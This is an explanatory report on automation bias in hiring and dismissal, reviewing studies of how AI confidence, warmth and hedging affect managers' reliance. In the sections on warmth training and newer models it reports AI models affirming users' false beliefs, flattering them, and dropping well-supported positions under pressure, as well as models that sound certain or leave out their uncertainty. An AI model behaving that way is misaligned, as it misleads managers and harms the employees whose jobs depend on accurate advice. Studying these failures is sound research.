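# Whether AI that sounds certain or compassionate misleads managers, and the evidence on automation bias in hiring, discipline and dismissal

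## What is automation bias, and how does it differ from reasonable trust in a machine?

A manager is deciding whether to dismiss an employee. An AI system has processed his attendance records, two years of performance reviews and a colleague's complaint, and it recommends dismissal. The system has processed more records than the manager will ever read, but she has worked beside the employee and heard his side of the complaint, and none of that went into the system. She has to decide how much weight to give the recommendation. If she gives it too much, she may dismiss someone because of an error in the recommendation that she could have caught, and if she gives it too little, she may reject good evidence in favour of a hunch.

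Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other available information, even when the output is wrong. Psychologists have studied it under that name since the 1990s. The term is easy to over-apply, because someone who follows an accurate machine will agree with it most of the time and sometimes accept its errors, yet may still be acting sensibly.

### From the cockpit to the personnel file

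The idea of automation bias came from aviation, where airlines and regulators had blamed many accidents on human error and had handed more and more of the flying to computers. Two psychologists, Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago, suspected that the computers were also creating new kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five of their studies, describes two. People make errors of commission when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

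A manager makes an error of commission if she dismisses someone on a recommendation based on another employee's attendance record, when she could easily have checked the right one. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks harassment because the software, which processes only sales figures, didn't flag it.

In Skitka's main experiment, 80 undergraduates completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a button press. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no prompt on six events, and on six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.

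Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it gave no prompt for, while students who flew without an aid missed 0.18. When the aid gave wrong directives, students followed an average of 3.92 out of six, and 23% followed all six. It is fair to call this "bias" because the right answer was on the screen and Skitka had told the students which instruments to believe.

The same students still did better overall than those without the aid, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid caused errors that nobody would otherwise have made, but it prevented more than it caused. The students guessed that it caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Skitka's students show why, because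 they underrated the aid and still made mistakes by relying on it. A manager may likewise say she is sceptical of AI, but that doesn't show how much she relies on it.

The people in the simulator who followed the computer might have looked at the gauges and discounted them, or they might never have looked. To test this, Skitka gave 70 students both readings directly. She asked them to imagine a pilot whose computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show the other engine failing, and she told them how reliable each source was. Across 18 versions of the choice, the students mostly went with the more reliable source and showed no preference for the computer (an average of 0.01 on a scale from −1, always the gauges, to +1, always the computer). Skitka concluded that the people in the simulator had probably failed to check the evidence rather than weighed it badly.

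In two further scenarios, when only one source called for action, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor, students leaned towards that source, whether it was the computer or the gauges. Some apparent deference to a machine may therefore be a preference for acting over doing nothing. The same ambiguity could arise when a machine recommends dismissal, since that is also a recommendation to act. However, students' answers to a hypothetical question about a reactor, given for course credit, are weak evidence of how people make decisions about a colleague's job.

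Later work also treated attention as central. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and gave a joint account of automation bias and complacency, which researchers had until then treated separately. Complacency is the lax monitoring of a system that usually works. The review found that it sets in when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. These findings suggest that long experience may not protect a busy manager from complacency.

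For a long time, few people asked whether automation bias carries over to managers. In *Changing the means of managerial work*, Langer, König and Busch (2020) pointed out that automation research had focused on factories and aircraft, and that little was known about management. They took hiring as their case, but when a manager sees the system's output matters for any personnel decision. A manager who sees the ranking of applicants before reading their files may anchor on it and attend only to the names at the top, whereas one who reads the files first has her own view to compare with the ranking.

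Automation bias is much harder to show in a manager than in a student in a simulator. Skitka's gauges were always right, and she had fixed the correct response to every event in advance. A personnel file can be wrong, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether an employee deserved dismissal. The employer also never finds out how a dismissed employee would have done if he had stayed.

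### When is deference a mistake?

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. European Union law on AI also uses the term. "Over-rely" implies that there is a right amount of reliance, which takes some work to determine.

Deference means adopting an adviser's recommendation instead of one's own judgement, whether or not the recommendation is right, so it is neither good nor bad in itself. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, which, as Raees and Papangelis stress, requires the ability to tell them apart.

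Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 decisions about whether to dismiss or keep an employee, and suppose (unrealistically) that each has a correct answer. The AI is right on 80. Dana follows 90% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice. Luis follows 95% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Agreement with the AI (of 100) |
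|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 72 | 5 | 77 | 87 |
| Luis | 76 | 10 | 86 | 86 |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

Dana does worse than the AI would have done without her. She catches five of its errors but overrules it eight times when it is right. Luis catches ten errors and wrongly overrules it four times. Yet the last column shows that Dana agrees with the AI 87 times and Luis 86, so an auditor who counted only agreements would conclude that they use it in the same way.

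A human reviewer improves on the AI only if she catches more errors than she adds by overruling it when it is right. If the AI is right four times in five, right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so she has to be more than four times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Dana is only two and a half times as likely (25% against 10%), while Luis is ten times as likely.

A manager who cannot tell good advice from bad at all does best by always following the AI. If she overrules it on a random 20% of cases, she loses 16 of its right answers and corrects 4 of its wrong ones, which leaves her with 68 correct decisions. If she never overrules it, she gets 80 right, even though she follows all 20 wrong recommendations. It would be odd to call that a bias. Her deference becomes an error only if she could have told some of the wrong recommendations from the right ones, using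 what she already knew or could have found out with reasonable effort.

That last clause matters in dismissals because a manager can nearly always find out more by opening the record or asking the employee. If she says she had no means of judging the recommendation, she may only mean that she did not look, which is what Skitka thought had happened in the simulator.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) turns this into a way of scoring people. It compares each person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, so nobody is marked down for missing what they had no way to detect. It then divides the shortfall into two parts. One is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall. The other, which the paper calls discrimination loss, comes from failing to distinguish cases where the AI is more likely to be right from cases where the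 person is. The two losses call for different remedies. Telling Dana to trust the AI less might change how often she follows it without making her any better at choosing when to.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar result. Participants worked with an AI that was right on 75% of trials, and the researchers varied how the interface presented its advice. With one interface, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the right advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. The interface changed how often people followed the AI but barely changed their ability to tell when they should. Following it more often still led to more correct decisions, because the AI was usually right. Over the whole experiment, participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice on about 64%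 of trials, compared with the 75% they would have reached by accepting all of it.

Deferring too little to a machine can therefore do as much harm as deferring too much. One version of this failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it outperforms human judgement. Langer and colleagues trace it to older research in which combining information about people by formula led to better decisions than combining it by intuition, yet people were reluctant to use the formula. Some experiments have found the same reluctance among recruiters. Automation bias and algorithm aversion can coexist, since one person can over-rely and under-rely on a machine in the same week, as Dana does when she follows 15 wrong recommendations and rejects 8 right ones.

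### How researchers measure reliance

Most experiments use what psychologists call a judge-advisor design. A person makes a decision, sees the advice, and then decides again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the design to research on advice between people. Where the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

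Suppose the manager puts the risk that an employee will repeat his misconduct at 50 out of 100. The AI puts it at 80, and she settles on 70. Her weight of advice is (70 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 0.67, which means she moved two thirds of the way from her estimate to the AI's. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely.

Her weight of advice, 0.67, measures how far she moved but doesn't measure whether she should have. If the true risk was 80, the advice cut her error from 30 points to 10, but if it was 55, the advice raised her error from 5 points to 15. Even a high weight can be reasonable, since a person who knows that her adviser is more accurate than she is should move most of the way toward the advice.

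For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often count agreements instead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the standard formulas. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. The switch fraction is a better measure of influence, because a manager who would have made the same decision anyway has not deferred to the AI. Neither measure accounts for whether the person or the AI was right.

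Researchers sort disagreements between a person and an AI by outcome. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes. If the person was right and the AI wrong, holding firm is good and switching is overreliance. If the person was wrong and the AI right, switching is good and holding firm is what this report calls under-reliance. The scheme gives two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where her first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she held firm, out of those where her first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

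Suppose a manager and an AI disagree on 20 cases, with the AI right in 12 and the manager right in 8. She switches to the AI's answer in 9 of the 12 and keeps her own in 2 of the 8. Her relative AI reliance is 0.75, which looks healthy, but her relative self-reliance is only 0.25. Her switch fraction, 15 out of 20, is also 0.75, and wouldn't show that she gave up most of her correct answers.

These schemes handle one case awkwardly, and it may be common in dismissals. A manager wrongly decides to dismiss someone, consults the AI, which also recommends dismissal, and goes ahead. Raees and Papangelis show that an older way of scoring counts this as overreliance because she followed wrong advice, while the scheme built on disagreements leaves it out because the advice changed nothing. Neither result is quite satisfying, since the advice did not change her mind but may have stopped her from reconsidering.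 An experiment that records only her first and last answers cannot detect that effect.

Raees and Papangelis found 22 peer-reviewed studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of them used novices, such as crowd workers recruited online. Nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The measures are sound enough, but they have mostly been used on people with little stake in the outcome.

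### Sounding sure and sounding kind

The measures above cover what a system recommends but not how it words the advice. An AI system that a manager consults in conversation can also sound certain or compassionate, and both terms need defining.

Expressed confidence is the certainty that an AI conveys. It may come as a number ("90% likely"), in words such as "I'm not sure", or through a flat, assertive style without hedging. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a system assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 recommendations and 90 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident.

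Good calibration doesn't by itself show a manager which recommendations are wrong. If the AI in the earlier example, which is right on 80 choices out of 100, labels every choice "80% confident", its calibration is perfect, but Dana still can't tell which 20 to reject. Its stated confidence can help her only if it is lower on the wrong answers than on the right ones. If the AI sounds equally sure of everything and its tone also makes her less inclined to open the file, she may end up worse off than with the recommendation alone.

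Warmth is a friendly, caring style of response. In this report, "empathetic" and "compassionate" describe how a system sounds, not what, if anything, it feels. Warmth is different from sycophancy, which is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy can occur without warmth, and a warm system can still contradict its user.

A system that sounds caring could easily push a personnel decision in different directions, depending on whether it comforts the manager or shows concern for the employee. It might tell the manager that this must be a hard week for her and that she has clearly been patient with the employee. Such comfort may make whatever she was already inclined to do feel more acceptable. Or it might tell her that the employee has had a difficult year and that she should hear his account before she decides. This concern may slow her down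 and lead her to reread the file, but it may also make a harsh recommendation seem more considered than it is, because the output mentions his circumstances and recommends dismissal anyway.

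## Does an AI's tone show whether it is right?

An AI's tone can mislead a manager only if it affects how much weight she gives the advice and is a poor guide to whether the advice is right. If an AI sounded certain only when it was correct, she would be right to trust it when it sounded certain. Researchers need experiments on people to learn how they respond to tone. They can test how well tone matches accuracy by asking models questions with known answers and comparing how sure the models sound with how often they are right.

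Suppose an AI advises on 100 personnel decisions, and suppose (unrealistically, as before) that each has a correct answer. The AI sounds certain on 60 of them and is right on 51, or 85%. It sounds unsure on the other 40 and is right on 24, or 60%. A manager could follow it every time, or follow it only when it sounds certain and decide the other 40 cases herself.

| What the manager does | Correct when the AI is certain (of 60) | Correct when the AI is unsure (of 40) | Total correct (of 100) |
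|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 51 | 24 | 75 |
| Decides the unsure cases herself and gets 70% right | 51 | 28 | 79 |
| Decides the unsure cases herself and gets 55% right | 51 | 22 | 73 |

The manager gains from the AI's hedging only if she correctly judges more than 60% of the cases where it sounds unsure, because the AI gets 60% of them right. She may not, since cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for her too. Even if she gets all of them right, she still accepts nine wrong recommendations that sounded certain.

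If the AI sounds certain on all 100 cases, the manager can no longer tell which 40 to decide herself, so she misses the extra four correct decisions, even if she is just as good at those cases as before.

An AI's stated confidence can be useful even if it is poorly calibrated. If that confidence were 99% on the 60 cases and 90% on the 40, it would be too high on both, but a manager who had learned the pattern would still know which recommendations to check.

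### When researchers ask for a number

The simplest way to measure a language model's expressed confidence is to ask it for a probability. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right on 79% of questions. Even so, their more confident answers were right more often.

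The models were overconfident mainly on hard questions. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% correct, and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well. To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues gave each model a person's sex and minimum age and asked it to guess the age at death. The model also had to state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers could check against official life tables. On average, the models gave a 34.2% probability that their guess was within one year, when the real probability was 9.6%.

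As questions get harder, people's confidence also falls less than their accuracy does. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. On the lifespan questions, confidence matched accuracy much more closely in "reasoning" models, which developers market as better at working through problems, than in ordinary chat models. The reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, against 66.5% and 52.8% for the chat models. Overconfidence on hard questions matters for managers because they probably consult an AI more often about difficult cases than easy ones.

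ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They made some of the questions unanswerable on purpose, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored the models with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model assigns to its answer being right, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. A model that guessed at random among four options and correctly gave each guess a 25% probability would score 0.1875 on average.

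Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, and it would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence on all of them. Its lower score means that it tended to state more confidence when it was right than when it was wrong. The manager in the example needs that kind of difference, but the unanswerable questions probably made it easier to produce, and few questions about an employee are so obviously beyond anyone's knowledge. A human volunteer scored 0.105, but one person with a minute per question is weak evidence of how the models compare with people in general.

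Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, even though it was newer than several models that beat it. In smaller models, stated confidence can be almost useless as a sign of accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, small enough for an employer to run on its own computers, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. They behave much like the AI in the example that sounds certain on all 100 cases.

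### When nobody asks for a number

Managers who ask an AI about an employee seldom ask for a probability. Instead, they get an impression of how sure the answer sounds, which may be less informative than a probability.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one. As the descriptions went from very detailed to vague, the models' error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and their reported uncertainty rose too. But the models' ordinary messages seldom mentioned this uncertainty. Clarification requests appeared in between 3.5% and 16.7% of turns, and the messages often just repeated the person's vague description. People who saw only these messages could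 not tell right choices from wrong ones.

The models' reported uncertainty was not always reliable either. When the researchers added pieces that were easy to confuse with the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the reported uncertainty hardly changed. Solving a puzzle is also very different from judging a misconduct case. Still, the experiment compares what a model reports when asked with what it reports unprompted, and a manager usually sees only the unprompted output.

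Even the confidence figure a model gives when asked may not reflect all the usable information inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads an estimate of accuracy from inside the model and adjusts the stated confidence to match. The adjusted figures were much better calibrated than the models' original ones.

Language models may leave out hedges because of how developers train them on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose one answer is "The record supports dismissal" and the other is "The record probably supports dismissal, but two of the dates conflict." If raters tend to prefer the first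 because it is clearer and they can't check the dates, the language model learns to leave out the hedge whether its answer is right or wrong.

Poelitz and colleagues cite Zhou and co-authors, who argue that preference training penalises expressions of uncertainty. They also cite a study of models trained on preferences, in which the confidence the models stated matched how often they were right more closely than the probabilities they assigned to their own words. Preference training may therefore do more harm to a model's everyday wording than to the confidence figures it gives on request.

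A different training target would reward hedging when it is warranted. In the example's 40 cases where the AI is right 60% of the time, stating 100% confidence on all of them gives it a Brier score of 0.40, while stating 60% gives it 0.24, where lower is better. Developers can train models on scores like this, but they need questions with known answers, and dismissal decisions seldom have them.

### What happened when researchers trained models to be warm?

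Unlike a confident tone, a caring tone doesn't imply anything about how likely the advice is to be right. It could still be a bad sign if the training that produces it also makes the model less accurate.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to make the chatbot's replies warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned the five models, or trained them further, on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the new versions of the models sounded warmer.

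The researchers gave the original and warm versions the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm versions' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher, a large increase for models that started with error rates between 4% and 35%. Errors rose by 8.6 points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The headline figure of 10 to 30 points seems to describe particular models and conditions, because these averages are lower.

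The gap in errors between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote. It grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to the question, and shrank to 5.24 when they added admiration or deference towards the model. They also tested sycophancy by adding a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', and the difference was 12.1 points if the user also expressed an emotion. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief, and the effect was strongest when the user expressed sadness.

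A manager could easily write a message like this. She might tell the AI that she is dreading a meeting with an employee and is sure he lied about his hours, then ask what to do. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test workplace questions, but they found early evidence that warm models also affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice.

The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gave slightly different figures from the published version. It reported a 5.2-point rise in errors on conspiracy theories, compared with 5.4 in the published version. It also described the 11.9-point gap for sad users as nearly double a baseline of 6.8 points. The published version describes the same gap as 60% larger than 7.43 points, which is the average effect in both versions. The published title is more cautious, with "can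 reduce accuracy" in place of "makes them less reliable". The press release (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) is less precise than either version. It describes the chatbots as up to 30% less accurate, which could mean a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%, for instance, is 30 percentage points but a relative fall of a third.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked in several ways whether warmth was the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 6.99 points. In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged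 from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself cause the large losses.

The experiment compared two versions of each model, so it doesn't show that warmer answers from the same model are more likely to be wrong. A manager normally sees only one version. If it sounds equally warm about everything, she can't use its warmth to tell which answers to doubt, and the same is true of constant certainty. Lower accuracy also doesn't mean that people will defer more. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) varied an assistant's tone and found that warmth alone made it less persuasive and did not detectably change reliance.

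### Is warmth to blame?

When Ibrahim and colleagues simply instructed three of the models to be warm, the losses were smaller and less consistent, though errors still rose by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b when the user stated a false belief. They do not claim that every way of making a model warm has the same effect.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, go further and dispute that warmth was the main cause. They argue that the original experiment lacked a comparison with models trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They rebuilt the training set at about ten times the size and fine-tuned three small models on it, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests both teams used.

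| Model | Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| | Misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| | Medicine | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | General knowledge | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| | Misconceptions | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| | Medicine | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General knowledge | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| | Misconceptions | 73 | 70 | 71 |
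| | Medicine | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Averaged over the nine rows, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on the original replies and by 5.9 points after training on the warm ones, so warmth seems not to have added to the drop. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

This conflicts with the cold-style check, in which training on the same kind of conversations did little harm. Model size may explain part of the difference. Shi and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the cold-style check used much larger ones, and the small Llama was the only model in the earlier experiment to lose general ability. Question format may also matter. Shi and colleagues tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers and found little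 effect on their own multiple-choice test. A model that must pick A, B, C or D has less room to soften its answer for the user.

Shi and colleagues' other results on warmth are also mixed. When they trained on examples that resembled the test questions, warm training changed accuracy on these three tests by no more than 3 points. But on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its earlier answers, warm training lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points. Each model scored higher on this test with training that varied the tone with the subject than with warm training. Instructions had a similar effect. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything cut its general-knowledge score from 73.2% to 62.0%, while telling it to save warmth for emotional matters gave its best score. The safest reading is that uniform warmth can do harm, but that fine-tuning itself may account for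 much of the loss in small models. Nobody seems to have repeated the warmth training on the leading models of 2026.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Researchers have tested newer models for sycophancy without first training them to be warm. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user put pressure on eight current models over five messages and five replies. The share of scenarios in which a model gave way, flattered the user or otherwise failed the sycophancy test ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4%. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured ones that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had already failed, so these are not rates for ordinary use. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites an evaluation under more ordinary conditions, in which 11 models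 affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

The most common failure in the FIGS conversations was abandoning a well-supported position when the user insisted without offering new evidence. Of the failures that the scoring model cited, 94% came after the first reply. Pulipaka and colleagues illustrate their scoring rules with a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. An AI fails if it says that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent, then calls the delay deliberate when the team lead asks it to take his side. It also fails if it drafts a demand for dismissal based on the missed deadline alone. A real manager who pressed an AI in this way might take its final answer as independent support, when it was only repeating her view.

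An instruction to put accuracy first cut the failure rate for every model, to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also made the models colder. In scenarios that tested whether models responded properly to what users had shared about their feelings or circumstances, Gemini failed 41.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote an instruction that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and tried it on four models. Sycophancy fell by roughly half or more from its original level (to 24.9% for Gemini), and the models were no colder than before. At least on these scenarios, then, a model can sound warm and still give in to users less often. They adjusted the instruction by hand to do well on their own test, so it may work less well on a manager's real questions.

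## Do people follow an AI more, and err more, when it sounds certain?

The wording of a language model's answer is often a poor guide to whether the answer is right. This matters because people have learned from dealing with one another to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. A colleague who has read an employee's file will usually sound surer about it than one who has only heard about the case, so a manager with no time to read the file can simply believe whichever colleague sounds surer. Psychologists call this shortcut the confidence heuristic.

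In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), Price and Stone had people compare two imaginary financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate estimates, and the other gave more extreme ones than his results justified. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more.

People also care about an adviser's calibration when they can judge it, and a confident adviser loses more credibility when he turns out to be wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie asked people to judge witnesses in a trial. At first, people found a witness more credible if she was sure of everything. Once they learned that she had got a detail wrong, they found her less credible than a witness who had made the same mistake but had said she was unsure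 of that detail.

According to Poelitz and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found that an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers were correct, but the accuracy people had seen for themselves had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its advice. This is reassuring for tasks where mistakes soon come to light, such as sorting invoices, but less so for dismissals, because employers seldom learn whether one was a mistake. A manager may then have little to go on except how sure the AI sounds, or how well it has done on unrelated tasks, such as drafting letters.

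### How much difference does the wording make?

*Hedging* means adding words that signal doubt, such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Zhou and co-authors, measured how often people relied on an AI's answer instead of checking for themselves, depending on the phrase that opened the answer. The table gives some of the results.

| Opening words | How often people relied on the answer |
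|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase received about 25 responses. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large for that. These figures measure how much people relied on the answers, but not whether that reliance was justified.

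Wording had a smaller and less straightforward effect when people saw full answers. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, analysed answers from 304 adults in the United States. Each participant rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI's response to each. The researchers used a language model to write the responses in three tones. The hedged version included phrases such as "I'm not sure", the emphatic version words such as "undoubtedly", and the neutral version neither. They also varied how many facts, statistics and sources each response contained.

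On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 13.2 after an emphatic one and 15.6 after a neutral one. They were also more likely to change sides after a neutral response than after a hedged one. Emphatic responses were not detectably more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides, although people felt that emphatic and neutral responses had influenced them about equally.

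Wu and colleagues suggest that excessive confidence may make an AI less persuasive. A manager might well be suspicious of a system that declares an employee "undoubtedly" guilty, and "The record supports dismissal" may persuade her more than "The record undoubtedly supports dismissal". She will probably see the more neutral wording most often, since the researchers noticed that the model left out words like "might" and "possibly" unless they asked for them.

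Hedging also made people more likely to move away from the AI's position, which they did on 22.7% of trials after a hedged response and 17.6% after a neutral one. The paper's text gives 45.1% for emphatic responses, but the figure calculated from its counts is about 17.5%. Some of these moves were misunderstandings, since in about one trial in ten people misread which side the AI was on.

People who started out unsure moved further towards the AI's answer, and its tone made more difference to them. This matters for personnel decisions because a manager is likely to consult an AI when she can't make up her mind. If she already has a firm view of the case, the AI's tone may not change it much.

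The experiment can't show that a confident tone leads people into error, because the AI was always right about the factual claims and the opinions had no correct answers. People's accuracy on the factual claims rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read the AI's responses, and doubting it could only lower their accuracy. Wu and colleagues also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Because the AI was never wrong on these claims, those people had probably resisted its advice, so excluding them may slightly exaggerate its influence.

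### Longer answers can sound surer

Longer explanations can also make an AI seem more certain. Steyvers and co-authors (2025) tested this in an experiment with 301 participants, which Koch (2026) reviews in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*. The longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People are sometimes right to be swayed by length. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, people were more likely to change their minds when a response contained more facts and sources, which is sensible if the facts are relevant and true. But a language model can write a long explanation of a wrong answer as easily as of a right one. If it has confused two employees' attendance records, it can still produce a page on the pattern of absences, the company's policy and the need for consistency. The length may reassure the manager even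 though every paragraph rests on the same mistake.

### When does hedging help people reject wrong answers?

Hedging can make people less willing to follow any of the AI's advice, right or wrong, or less willing to follow the wrong advice in particular. Discussions of hedging often fail to distinguish these two effects.

Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations on whether to dismiss or keep an employee, and 80 are right. The manager either follows each recommendation or does the opposite. When the AI doesn't hedge, she follows 90% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones. The table compares this with what happens if hedging makes her less likely to follow any recommendation, and if it mainly helps her reject the wrong ones.

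| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Agreement with the AI (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedging | 72 | 2 | 74 | 90 |
| Hedging lowers all deference to 60% | 48 | 8 | 56 | 60 |
| Hedging mainly exposes wrong advice | 68 | 14 | 82 | 74 |

Her agreement with the AI falls in both cases, but in one she makes 18 more mistakes and in the other she makes 8 fewer. The general formula, for someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often, is:

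share of correct decisions = p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

Following less of an AI's advice leads to more mistakes if the AI is right more than half the time, and to fewer if it is right less than half the time. Experimenters often make an AI wrong far more often than a useful product would be, to observe enough errors. General distrust may therefore look wiser in their results than it would be in an office where the AI is usually right.

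*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), by Kim and co-authors, is the best-known experiment on hedging. It had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and answered more accurately. An exploratory analysis attributed the gain in accuracy to people following fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still followed some. An impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

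Later papers disagree about what this experiment found. Wu and colleagues cite it as evidence that first-person hedging reduces reliance on wrong answers, while Poelitz and colleagues cite it as evidence that hedging reduces acceptance without improving accuracy. The abstract by Kim and co-authors supports Wu and colleagues' account, because it reports better accuracy as well as less agreement.

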